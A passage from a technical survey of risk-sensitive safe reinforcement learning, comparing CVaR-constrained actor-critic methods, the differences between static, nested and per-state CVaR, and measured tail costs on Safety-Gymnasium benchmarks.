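2. Have the actor propose an action for each stored state, and have the critic predict the quantiles of its cost return.
3. Average the highest αN of the N quantiles to get CVaR.
4. Change the actor's parameters to reduce its loss.
5. Update the Lagrange multiplier.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC) uses an actor loss of this form:

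L = E[ λ CVaR_α(Z(s, a)) − Q(s, a) + β log π(a|s) ].

Here Q is the predicted reward, and the last term is Soft Actor-Critic's bonus for random choices, with weight β. The multiplier follows

λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR_α − d)),

where η is a small step size. The budget d appears only in the multiplier update. Subtracting it from CVaR in the actor loss would make no difference, because a constant has no slope.

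Reducing the loss requires the gradient of CVaR with respect to the actor's parameters. To compute it, the program writes the action as a smooth function of those parameters and separately drawn noise, then applies the chain rule. The gradient is an average over only the quantiles in the upper tail. Each quantile's term is its derivative with respect to the action, multiplied by the action's derivative with respect to the parameters.

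Suppose the action is a robot's speed and the cost critic has 20 quantiles, so the worst tenth consists of the top two. If these are 20 and 40, the CVaR is 30. Per unit of speed, they rise by 10 and 50, so CVaR rises by 30, while the predicted reward rises by 12. At λ = 0.5, the weighted rise in CVaR is 15, which exceeds the rise in reward, so the actor slows down. At λ = 0.3, the weighted rise is only 9, so the actor speeds up. The CVaR of 30 is 5 over the budget of 25, so a step size of 0.01 raises λ by 0.05.

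### When the predicted tail is wrong

The actor depends on the slope of the predicted CVaR, while the multiplier λ depends on its level. If the critic's CVaR is 10 too low at every speed, its slopes are still correct, so the actor responds correctly for any given λ. But λ stops rising when the predicted CVaR reaches 25, at which point the true CVaR is 35.

Even if the critic's CVaR is correct at the current speed, a wrong slope can push the actor toward higher cost. Suppose the critic predicts that the highest quantile will fall by 30 per unit of speed, when it would actually rise by 50. The predicted slope of CVaR is then −10 instead of 30, so the cost term rewards higher speed, and raising λ makes the actor speed up more.

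If the critic misses a rare crash and predicts only zeros, both the level and the slope are 0. The multiplier then falls to 0, and even a large multiplier would have no effect. Actors also tend to find such errors, because they search for actions with low predicted cost.

SL-SAC protects the multiplier λ from errors in the critic by updating it from the CVaR of a window of recent episode costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* contrasts this with WCSAC, whose multiplier uses the critic's estimate and can stay too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Gaussian WCSAC's low multiplier in PointGoal may be an example of this.

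The paper also proves that a CVaR update responds more strongly to violations than a mean update, which follows from CVaR never being below the mean. For the policy with a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, the mean is 15 under budget and lowers λ, while CVaR is 75 over budget and raises it. But SL-SAC's actor still gets its gradient from the critic, so if the critic fails to predict the crash, λ keeps rising while the actor has no gradient to follow.

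Episode costs also give a noisy signal when violations are rare. The earlier policy's episodes cost 7 with probability 0.99 and 308 with probability 0.01, so its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 37, which is over budget. A window of 50 episodes contains no costly episode about 60% of the time, and the CVaR estimated from it is then 7, which lowers λ. With one costly episode in the window, the estimate is 67.

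A designer can also fix the multiplier. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) kept theirs at 100 because varying it made training too unstable. A fixed multiplier does not adjust to meet a budget, so they apply a limit while the agent acts. Their critic predicts how well a separate safety policy could recover from the current state. When the average of the worst predicted quantiles crosses a threshold, the safety policy takes control. They tested this on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated drone.

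### A general formulation

Zhang and Weng allow a limit on any function of the cost distribution that has a slope, or at its corners a range of slopes. The function can be the mean, the variance, CVaR or several of these at once. Their algorithm, SDPO, replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, adding

(1/B) ln(d − ρ)

to the actor's objective for each constraint, where ρ is the predicted risk and B is a constant. The slope of this term is the slope of ρ times −1/(B(d − ρ)), so the barrier acts like a multiplier that grows as the risk nears the budget. With B = 20 and a budget of 25, the weight is 0.005 at a risk of 15 and 0.05 at a risk of 24.

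Training has to start from a safe policy, because the logarithm is undefined when the risk is at or above the budget. Zhang and Weng suggest starting with a policy that stands still in navigation or holds cash in finance. The barrier also depends on the level of the predicted risk, so if the critic predicts 15 when the true risk is 30, the weight is only 0.005 even though the policy is already over budget.

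They compute CVaR separately for each starting state and average the results. This is less strict than taking CVaR across all episodes, although they describe it as the more cautious choice. If one start in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the rest always lead to 0, each start's CVaR equals its fixed cost, so the averaged CVaR is 10. CVaR across episodes at α = 0.1 is 100. Their argument compares the averaged CVaR with the CVaR of a cost averaged over starts, but a real episode has only one start.

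Zhang and Weng tested CVaR limits on rewards. In random decision processes with 1,000 states, they required the worst tenth of returns to average at least 51. Over ten runs, SDPO and an earlier Lagrangian method both converged to that limit, SDPO faster. They also trained SDPO to invest using stock prices from 2019, with a CVaR limit meant to prevent losses. It eventually made more profit than unconstrained PPO, although one year of prices is little evidence about rare losses. In Safety Gym, they limited only the mean cost, so those experiments don't test tail safety. SDPO earned higher returns or learned faster there than the same barrier method without distributional critics, which is evidence that the distributional critics help.

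### Limiting a quantile

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) limits a quantile of the total cost, using quantile-constrained policy optimization (QCPO). This suits a designer who wants, say, no more than 5% of episodes to exceed the budget, however large the excess.

The slope of a quantile with respect to the policy is harder to estimate than that of CVaR because it depends on the probability density at the quantile, as does the noise in high quantiles. If a policy change raises the probability of exceeding the current quantile by 0.02, the quantile rises by about 2 where the density is 0.01 and by about 20 where it is 0.001.

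QCPO combines a distributional critic with large deviation theory, which describes how fast the probability of an extreme total falls. It enforces the probability limit with a Lagrange multiplier, and Jung and colleagues report that their trained policies met the limit. Such a policy could still have very large violations, because the constraint doesn't depend on their size.

### Weighting whole episodes

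An actor can also learn about risk without a distributional critic. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, sort the 30 episodes in each batch by total reward and give the worse ones more weight in the policy update. With their pessimistic setting, an episode at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one at the 95th. They apply this weighting to reward and use a multiplier to limit the mean cost.

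In six Safety Gym tasks with five seeds, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than risk-neutral ones under the same cost limit. This approach avoids errors in a predicted tail, but it needs complete new episodes for each update. If it used CVaR at α = 0.1, only three of the 30 episodes would affect the actor. A critic, by contrast, can learn from every stored transition, including those from earlier policies.

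### Trust regions and TRC

Trust-region methods such as CPO need no multiplier, because each update chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among nearby policies that are predicted to meet the constraint. TRC replaces CPO's limit on the mean cost with a limit on the Gaussian CVaR.

TRC has to predict the mean and variance of the cost return for a policy that it has not yet run. It trains one critic for the mean cost and one for the mean square. The target for the mean square comes from expanding the square of c + γZ′:

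c² + 2γc E[Z′] + γ² E[Z′²].

The program then reweights the recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose them, to estimate the new policy's mean and mean square. The variance is the mean square minus the squared mean.

*TRC* proves that the new policy's CVaR is at most an estimate of it plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. The working algorithm drops the penalty because it would make the updates too small, so the proof does not guarantee that each update is safe. The proof also assumes Gaussian costs. If no nearby policy meets the constraint, the algorithm chooses the update only to lower the predicted CVaR.

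The experiments used three simulated robots in Safety Gym, with five training seeds, α = 0.125 and a CVaR limit of 0.025 per step. The score was total reward divided by one plus the number of steps in hazards. TRC scored 12.9, 15.6 and 11.1 on the three robots, compared with 8.3, 12.9 and 6.0 for CPO and −0.2, 5.6 and 10.5 for WCSAC. TRC's reported CVaRs were between 0.016 and 0.019, within the limit.

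However, the paper also calculated these test CVaRs with the Gaussian formula. Hazard counts cannot be negative, so CVaR at α = 0.125 is at most eight times the mean. For WCSAC on the car robot, the paper reports a mean of 0.003 and a CVaR of 0.067, which is more than twice the largest possible value even allowing for rounding. For TRC on the four-legged robot, it reports a mean of 0.004 and a CVaR of 0.019, but a distribution with the same mean and variance could have a CVaR of about 0.028, which is above the safety limit.

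The paper also trained policies for a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation and ran each one for ten episodes in a real room with obstacles. TRC had no collisions and an average reward of 12.5. CPO collided in four episodes and had a reward of 3.2. WCSAC had no collisions but a reward of −0.6, which suggests that it avoided obstacles largely by doing little. Ten episodes are a small test, since a robot that collided in a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision.

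### Several constraints at once

The safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) extends this method to several constraints. Although it has quantile critics, its constraints still use TRC's formula, which is based on the mean and standard deviation. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* acknowledges that this measure is not a coherent risk measure.

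With several constraints, there is often no nearby policy that meets them all, especially early in training. An earlier method then reduced one violated constraint at a time, which can make another one worse. SDAC looks for a single change in the policy's parameters that works for all of them. It solves a quadratic program, which finds the smallest change x such that, for every constraint k,

g_k · x + c_k ≤ 0.

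Here g_k is the slope of the constraint's risk, and c_k is the required reduction. If a constraint is already satisfied with some margin, c_k is negative and the risk may rise a little. SDAC caps c_k at the largest reduction one update could achieve, and shortens the final step if that step would leave the trust region.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Its collision risk has gradient (1, 0) and must fall by 0.5. Its energy risk has gradient (−0.6, 0.8) and is at its limit. Reducing only the collision risk gives the step (−0.5, 0), which raises the energy risk by 0.3. The quadratic program gives (−0.5, −0.375), which reduces the collision risk by the same amount and leaves the energy risk unchanged. The paper proves that repeated steps of this kind satisfy all constraints in finite time if the constraints are convex in the parameters, which is generally untrue for neural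 networks.

### Targets with less bias

SDAC also changes the critic's training target to a mixture, as GMAC does. Each target in the mixture sums a different number of observed costs, then adds the critic's prediction for the rest. Targets with more observed costs pass on less of the critic's error but are noisier. Each extra step reduces a target's weight by a constant factor, the trace decay. SDAC uses ratios of action probabilities to correct for data from earlier policies. It builds the mixture backwards through a recorded run and compresses it to a fixed number of quantiles at each step to save memory.

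Longer targets can solve the problem of small repeated risks. In the earlier example, a robot has a 2% chance of crashing at each of 50 steps. With 16 quantiles and one-step targets, even a perfectly trained critic predicts only zeros. With a trace decay of 0.9, the first state's target assigns about 17% probability to a crash, even while the critic predicts zeros everywhere. That is well above the 3.1% that 16 quantiles can miss. The critic would still miss the 2% risk at the last step.

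The Safety Gym experiments tested a point robot and a car, each on a goal task and a button task, with five seeds. SDAC trained at α = 0.25 met its constraint on all four tasks. During training, it had on average 1.78 times fewer episodes whose total cost exceeded the threshold than the second-best method. SDAC trained at α = 1, which limits only the mean cost, failed on the car's button task.

WCSAC's costs hardly changed with α in these tests. The SDAC paper attributes this to WCSAC averaging the risks of separate states. The same kind of averaging weakens Zhang and Weng's CVaR limit. SDAC averages the mean and mean square over starting states before computing the variance, so differences between them count as risk.

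In a second set of experiments, two four-legged robots and a two-legged one learned to walk under three constraints: keep the body level, keep it high enough, and place the feet on time. The second-best method needed 1.93 times as many training steps as SDAC to satisfy all three. SDAC handled several constraints well in these runs, but they used α = 1 and so did not test whether it controls the tail. In the ablations, a higher trace decay reduced violations but also lowered reward because the targets became noisier.

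### Exploring when tail data are scarce

If the critic overestimates the risk of an action, a risk-averse actor avoids that action and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. The agent may then settle on a safe policy that earns little reward.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), which collects data with a separate exploratory policy close to the current one. An ensemble of critics estimates each action optimistically, with a high value for reward and a low value for the CVaR of cost. For instance, if the critics' average CVaR is 30 and their standard deviation is 8, subtracting one standard deviation gives 22. This is within a limit of 25, so the exploratory policy may try the action. ORAC raises the weight on cost when the cost estimate exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

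The paper reports better trade-offs between reward and cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and in CityLearn, a simulation of energy management in buildings. But if the average of 30 was correct, the agent learns this by incurring the cost. That is acceptable in simulation, but a physical robot would need another safeguard while it explores.

SL-SAC trains an ensemble of reward critics and adds random noise to their updates, which keeps the critics different from one another and helps them escape poor solutions. It has only one cost critic, an implicit quantile network, because the same noise made quantile regression unstable. The ensemble therefore improves reward estimates but does not measure uncertainty about the cost tail.

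*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* compares the algorithm with five others on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, 30 test episodes without random actions, and a cost budget of 25. The algorithm had the lowest average cost on seven tasks, including one tie. The table shows average return and average cost for five of the tasks.

| Task | SL-SAC: return / cost | Quantile WCSAC: return / cost |
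|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,104 / 3.6 | 2,846 / 10.6 |
| Walker2d | 3,004 / 5.1 | 2,705 / 29.1 |
| Hopper | 1,293 / 12.5 | 1,040 / 15.4 |
| CarGoal | 22.2 / 10.1 | 10.3 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal | 11.0 / 16.9 | 5.5 / 3.2 |

SL-SAC earned more reward on all five tasks. On the two navigation tasks, its costs were also higher but stayed within budget. The two algorithms differ in their reward critics and their multipliers, so the comparison cannot show how much the episodic CVaR contributed.

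These are averages, which is a surprising choice for a method designed to control CVaR. An average cost of 12.5 allows a CVaR of up to 125 at α = 0.1. The average must be 2.5 or less to guarantee a CVaR within 25. SL-SAC's average cost was that low on three tasks, at 0 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and 2.4 on Swimmer.

In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, the limit was an average of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. Every method exceeded it, but SL-SAC had the lowest average cost. In a separate test of α from 0.2 to 1, smaller values reduced the average cost with little loss of reward.

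### Choosing what to practise

A safety critic can also produce more tail data by choosing the agent's training conditions. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, September 2026) does this for four-legged robots on rough ground. The method leaves the reward and the actor's loss unchanged and has no cost budget.

A single critic with 32 quantiles learns from all types of terrain, so experience on one terrain can improve predictions on another. It predicts a cost for excessive tilt, legs folded too close to the body, and contact between the upper or lower legs and the ground. For each state, the program averages the top two quantiles, which represent the worst 6% of outcomes. It then averages these values over the episode to get a score. Terrains with high scores appear more often in later training, as do random events, such as pushes,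 from high-scoring episodes. The program still chooses some terrains uniformly at random so that the robot keeps practising on all of them.

The critic ranked states well. In simulation, the 10% of states with the highest predicted tail were followed by body collisions within two seconds at 6.9 times the average rate. On a test with more of the difficult terrain, the failure rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for a curriculum based on how fast the robot was improving.

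The results show less clearly that the tail was essential. Over six seeds, the average success rate was 93.1% with the predicted CVaR, 90.4% with the same critic's predicted mean, and 91.4% with a CVaR calculated directly from recent episodes. The advantage over the predicted mean was 2.7 percentage points, but its standard deviation across seeds was 3.0, so Ovinnikov and colleagues do not claim that using the tail caused the improvement.

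They then tested policies from three training seeds on a real robot, with 100 crossings of a 25-centimetre step for each seed. The robot hit its lower legs in 10.7% of crossings, compared with 29.0% for the improvement-based curriculum and 25.7% for the standard one. It scuffed its feet 29.0 times per 100 crossings, about twice as often as with the improvement-based curriculum. Foot scuffs were not part of the safety cost, so the critic was not trained to predict them.

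## Risk at each step and risk over a whole episode

An actor can satisfy the wrong constraint even when its critic predicts every cost distribution correctly. The critic's CVaR describes the remaining cost from a single state, while tail safety concerns the total cost of an episode.

### Static, nested and per-state CVaR

Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.1, and there is no discounting. The total cost is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18, and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 1% that cost 2 and another 9% that cost 1, so the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1.

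Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step:

D(s, a) = CVaR_α( c + γ D(s′, a′) ).

The CVaR of the second step alone is 1. The recursion treats this 1 as a certain future cost. From the first step, the total is therefore 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, so the nested CVaR is 2. Both steps go wrong in only 1% of episodes, so the nested value corresponds to a much rarer event than α suggests. With 50 such steps, static CVaR is about 9 and nested CVaR is 50.

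Nested CVaR can also be too low. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms. With probability 0.9 it enters the first, where it has a 5% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise no cost. With probability 0.1 it enters the second, where the cost is always 50. The CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 50 in each room, so the nested CVaR is 50. Over whole episodes, 4.5% cost 100 and 10% cost 50, so the static CVaR is 72.5.

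Most distributional critics use a third approach, per-state CVaR. They learn the whole distribution of the cost return under the current policy, then compute its CVaR separately in each state. In the two-step example, this gives 1.1 at the first step and 1 at the second. With a small code change, a quantile critic would learn the nested CVaR instead. Each target would use the CVaR of the next state's quantiles rather than the quantiles themselves.

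### A correct critic and a wrong choice

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that choosing actions by per-state CVaR can fail to find either the best policy under static CVaR or the best policy under nested CVaR. This can happen even if the best policy depends only on the current state. Their counterexamples use rewards, but the same constructions work for costs.

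Suppose 80% of episodes end immediately with zero cost. In the other 20%, the robot reaches a junction where it can take a shortcut, which has a cost of 100 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise, or a detour, which always has a cost of 95. If it always takes the shortcut, 4% of episodes incur a cost of 100 and the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 40. If it always takes the detour, 20% of episodes incur a cost of 95 and the static CVaR is 95. With a budget of 50, only the shortcut meets the constraint. But at the junction, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 100 for the shortcut and 95 for the detour, so an actor that minimizes per-state CVaR takes the detour. The resulting policy exceeds the budget and has a mean cost of 19 instead of 4, even though the critic's predictions are exact.

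Now suppose the robot must choose at the start between a route that may lead to the shortcut and a certain cost of 95. The route has a per-state CVaR of 40, so minimizing per-state CVaR selects the route. Its nested CVaR is 100, because the shortcut has a nested CVaR of 100 and the robot reaches the junction with probability 0.2, which is more than α. Minimizing nested CVaR therefore selects the certain cost, so per-state CVaR does not optimize nested CVaR either.

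The junction also illustrates time inconsistency. The shortcut is the best plan at the start, but it no longer looks best if the robot recalculates CVaR on the way.

### Why past costs matter

Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimization formula suggests a better rule. For a fixed threshold η, the policy affects only one term in the formula, the expected amount by which the episode's total cost exceeds η. The best action therefore depends on how much of η earlier costs have used up.

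Suppose η is 100 and the robot can choose either a safe action that costs 20 or a risky one that costs 60 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The episode ends after this action.

| Cost so far | Expected excess over 100, safe action | Expected excess over 100, risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 20 | 6 |

With no cost so far, neither action can take the total above 100, so the robot can choose whichever earns more reward. With a cost of 60 so far, it should take the safe action. With a cost of 100, every further unit adds to the excess, so the robot should minimize its mean cost by taking the risky action. Per-state CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20 for the safe action and 60 for the risky one in all three cases, so a robot minimizing it would always choose the safe action.

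Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risk once it has collected enough reward, while Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, write that it becomes more cautious after good luck. Both can be true of the robot in the table. It should be more cautious at a past cost of 60 than at 100, as Moghimi and Ku describe, but with no past cost it has room for more risk, as Lim and Malik describe.

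### Adding past costs to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to recover a policy that needs no full history. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits them with the idea of adding to the state a "stock", a variable that tracks accumulated costs. One version stores the remaining threshold b, which starts at η. If the present step costs c, the total exceeds b exactly when the next cost return exceeds (b − c)/γ, so the update is

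b ← (b − c)/γ.

Without discounting, this simply subtracts each cost as it occurs.

*Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that for any policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the state and the accumulated reward and produces the same distribution of total reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) adds that, for static CVaR, the best such policy does not need to choose actions randomly. In the stopping problems of *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), the agent does not need to track accumulated reward, because it receives a single reward when it stops.

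The extended problem is harder to learn because the excess over the threshold is known only at the end of the episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that every earlier step has a reward of zero. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) tries to fix this by spreading the signal over the episode. An alternative approach adds a changing risk level to the state instead of past costs. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines the weaknesses of this approach.

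The threshold can also keep the search from finding the best policy. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that finds the best policy for a fixed threshold, sets the threshold to that policy's VaR, and repeats. At the junction, the detour policy has a VaR of 95. If the threshold is set there, the detour never exceeds it, while the shortcut exceeds it by 5 in 4% of episodes. The procedure therefore keeps the detour, with a CVaR of 95, even though the shortcut has a CVaR of 40. The procedure would find the shortcut if it started from a threshold of 0, so a program should try several thresholds.

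### Lim and Malik's algorithm

Lim and Malik keep an ordinary quantile critic and track the threshold b only when choosing actions. In the cost version, the agent uses the predicted quantiles to compute each action's expected excess over b, then picks the action with the lowest. If b is 0 at the junction, the expected excess is 20 for the shortcut and 95 for the detour, so the agent correctly takes the shortcut.

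The critic does not receive b as an input, so it must use one predicted distribution for all past costs. Lim and Malik prove guarantees only for problems whose best policy can ignore past costs, and they leave open whether training converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also objects that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution affect the policy. For example, if the critic initially predicts the costs of the detour policy, b starts at 95 and the agent keeps taking the detour.

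Lim and Malik tested the algorithm on a problem with three decisions. One action gave a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over a whole episode, the riskier action is better when α is above about 0.63, because random differences partly cancel over three steps. For the last decision alone, the threshold is about 0.83, so per-state CVaR makes that decision too cautious when α is between the two thresholds. The new algorithm achieved a better CVaR than the per-state method at every α tested, from 0.5 to 0.9.

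It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, especially at small α. This held for simulated prices and for real prices of ten stocks from 2016 to 2019, although the real data provided only ten test episodes per stock. In the Atari game *Asterix*, per-state CVaR at α = 0.25 did worse than ignoring risk, both on average and in the worst quarter of games. None of these tests had a separate cost budget.

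### An actor-critic for static risk

Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to actor-critic methods and to spectral risk measures. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles in which a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is an example that gives equal weight to the worst α fraction of outcomes and none to the rest. Moghimi and Ku often use a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR so that the actor also learns from ordinary episodes.

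Their method adds two numbers to the state, the discounted reward so far, S, and the current discount factor, C = γ^t. It then alternates between two stages:

1. Use the critic's distribution at the starting state to set the risk function. For CVaR, this means setting the threshold to the VaR.
2. Hold that function fixed and train the actor and critic. Convert each predicted remaining return G into an episode total, S + C × G, and weight it by its rank in the starting distribution.

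For costs, with α = 0.1, a predicted quantile would influence the actor only if past cost plus discounted remaining cost exceeded the starting state's VaR. Its weight would then be 10.

For finite problems, Moghimi and Ku prove that the second stage converges when the risk function is fixed. They also prove that alternating between the stages never makes the policy worse. Neither result rules out the method getting stuck with a poor policy, as in the junction example, and the first does not cover neural networks.

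The experiments used rewards, without a separate cost budget. Three simulated robots received random penalties for risky behaviour. A cheetah, for instance, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points on each step that it ran too fast. The table gives the average return and the CVaR at α = 0.2 over five seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic actor, and DSAC is a distributional version of Soft Actor-Critic.

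| Robot | TD3, static risk | TD3, no risk measure | DSAC, per-state risk | DSAC, no risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97.7 / 93.3 | 82.2 / 76.4 | 78.6 / 69.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 |
| Hopper | 101.2 / 99.1 | 100.1 / 95.3 | 54.4 / 46.6 | 62.2 / 52.9 |
| Walker2d | 97.2 / 93.6 | 82.3 / 67.0 | 80.2 / 27.3 | 75.6 / 31.0 |

The static objective clearly improved TD3's tail on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but made little difference on Hopper. The static objective's large advantage over per-state risk is harder to interpret because the base algorithms also differ, and on Hopper DSAC was far behind TD3 even without a risk measure. Moghimi and Ku add that critics like DSAC's mix the return with a bonus for random actions, and that a risk measure should not apply to this bonus.

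In a simulation of HIV treatment, TD3 with static risk had a CVaR at α = 0.1 of 53.8, compared with 30.8 for DSAC with per-state risk. But a second static version, built on a simpler actor-critic, reached only 16.2. A trading simulation gives a fairer comparison, because both versions used TD3 and differed only in how they applied risk. In that simulation, per-state risk produced more conservative policies with lower average returns.

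The static objective can also hurt performance. When Moghimi and Ku trained on Hopper from a fixed dataset, it lowered TD3's CVaR from 56.6 to 43.4. They suspect that noisy estimates of extreme quantiles caused the drop.

### A contraction proof for a different objective

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) aim to minimize expected cost plus a multiple of the CVaR of an episode's total violation cost. The CVaR term is a static risk, but their convergence theorem concerns an update that replaces the next state's violation-cost distribution with its CVaR, as a nested measure does. The theorem therefore doesn't establish convergence for the objective they aim to minimize.

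The algorithm's training target uses the mean of the next state's quantiles, and a separate penalty uses the CVaR of violation costs in stored transitions, so the algorithm matches neither the per-step nor the whole-episode form of risk. As printed, the penalty does not depend on the network's parameters, so it would not change the direction of training.

The proof also assumes that the difference between two distributions' CVaRs never exceeds their 1-Wasserstein distance, although at α = 0.1 it can be ten times as large. Nested CVaR does have a valid contraction proof, which Lim and Malik recall, but that proof uses the largest difference between predicted CVaR values as its distance.

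In 100 test episodes, a simulated robot trained with the CVaR penalty reached 448 goals, compared with 239 for the same quantile method without the penalty. The average violation cost was 0.05 in both cases. This is evidence of better performance at the same level of safety, but the experiment did not measure the tail of episode cost.

### Averaging over starting states

Episodes often start in different layouts, and the order of averaging then matters. Let p_i be the probability of starting state i, and let η* be the best threshold in the minimization formula for all episodes together. Splitting the expectation by starting state gives

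CVaR_α(C) = Σ_i p_i { η* + (1/α) E[max(C − η*, 0) | start i] } ≥ Σ_i p_i CVaR_α(C | start i).

The inequality holds because each starting state's CVaR uses the best threshold for that state, which may differ from η*. The CVaR over all episodes is therefore at least the average of the separate CVaRs.

This confirms that Zhang and Weng's averaged constraint is less strict than a constraint on the overall CVaR. If half of the layouts always have a cost of 100 and half always have a cost of 0, the average is 50, but the overall CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

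A program can estimate the overall CVaR by pooling the critic's quantiles from many sampled starting states and averaging the highest tenth of them. The samples need to be true starting states because stored transitions come mostly from the middle of episodes, where the remaining cost leaves out whatever the robot has already incurred.

### Discounted and undiscounted costs

Even with one starting state and a static risk measure, a discounted critic can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose each violation costs 1 and the budget is 25 per episode. One policy always causes 30 violations in a row from step 300, and another always causes 10 in a row from the start. Only the second policy is safe, but at γ = 0.99 the critic predicts a cost return at the start of 1.3 for the first policy and 9.6 for the second.

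Converting the budget does not solve this. Yang and colleagues' conversion gives a discounted limit of 2.5, but it assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. At the start of the episode, the policy with 30 violations would meet this limit and the one with 10 would exceed it. The critic predicts the approaching violations in later states, so the actor may still learn to avoid them, but no single prediction equals the episode's total.

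A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. At γ = 0.999, the two cost returns are 21.9 and 10.0 and the converted budget is 15.8, so the constraint accepts the right policy. But learning can be slower, because the error bound of the Bellman update takes 693 updates to halve, compared with 69 at γ = 0.99. A designer can also remove discounting if episodes have a fixed length, but the critic then needs the number of remaining steps as an input. SL-SAC updates its multiplier from observed episode costs, which avoids the mismatch there but not in its actor.

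### The case for nested risk

Nested risk measures are consistent over time. If two plans share the same first step, and one has lower nested risk than the other whatever that step leads to, then its nested risk from the start is no higher. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that nested measures also have natural Bellman equations, although it optimizes static CVaR, which is often easier to interpret. With nested CVaR, the best policy depends only on the current state, and there is no threshold to track or choose.

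Nested CVaR can suit safety better than a static measure because it applies the same caution whatever has happened before. In the earlier table, static CVaR favours the risky action once the robot has incurred a cost of 100, because the episode is already in the tail. A designer may not want a robot to become less cautious after an accident. Nested CVaR also makes sense if an operator may take over or restart the task halfway through.

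Choosing α and the budget is much harder, because the nested value does not correspond to a fixed share of bad episodes. In the example with 50 steps, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the nested CVaR from 50 to 10, close to the static CVaR of 9 at α = 0.1. With 1,000 steps, the nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is 200, while the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 117. To set a particular limit on episode cost, a designer would have to adjust the nested measure for each task and check the result on complete episodes.

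## Measured tail safety on benchmark tasks

Testing whether a policy is tail-safe requires running it for many complete episodes and examining those with the highest costs. Most papers on safe reinforcement learning report only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail on a common benchmark for several algorithms, including some with quantile or Gaussian cost critics.

### The benchmark and its budget

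*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark as a successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot drives to a series of targets (Goal), presses highlighted buttons (Button), pushes a box to a target (Push) or circles an area (Circle). Depending on the task, it incurs costs for entering hazard zones, touching vases, or hitting pillars or moving objects. In the velocity tasks, a legged robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. It can reduce this cost by slowing down, whereas a navigating robot has to find a way around the obstacles.

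The usual cost budget is 25 per episode. With 1,000 steps and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, this allows violations on 2.5% of steps. Ji and colleagues report each algorithm's average cost as a multiple of the budget. On the velocity tasks, four of the 48 averages in their table exceed the budget, although they write that every constrained algorithm met it. On the navigation tasks, just over half of the 160 averages exceed it.

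Gao and colleagues also report average costs, as does *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. One exception is *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. According to Tetteh and Fleming, it reports CVaR at 0.5 and 0.25 on modified tasks with 400 steps and a budget of 10.

### The tails of mean-constrained algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, using the actor's mean action instead of a random one, and averaged the ten highest costs to estimate CVaR at α = 0.1. They first tested five standard algorithms that constrain only the mean cost. Three use a Lagrange multiplier, and the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, are trust-region methods.

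| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
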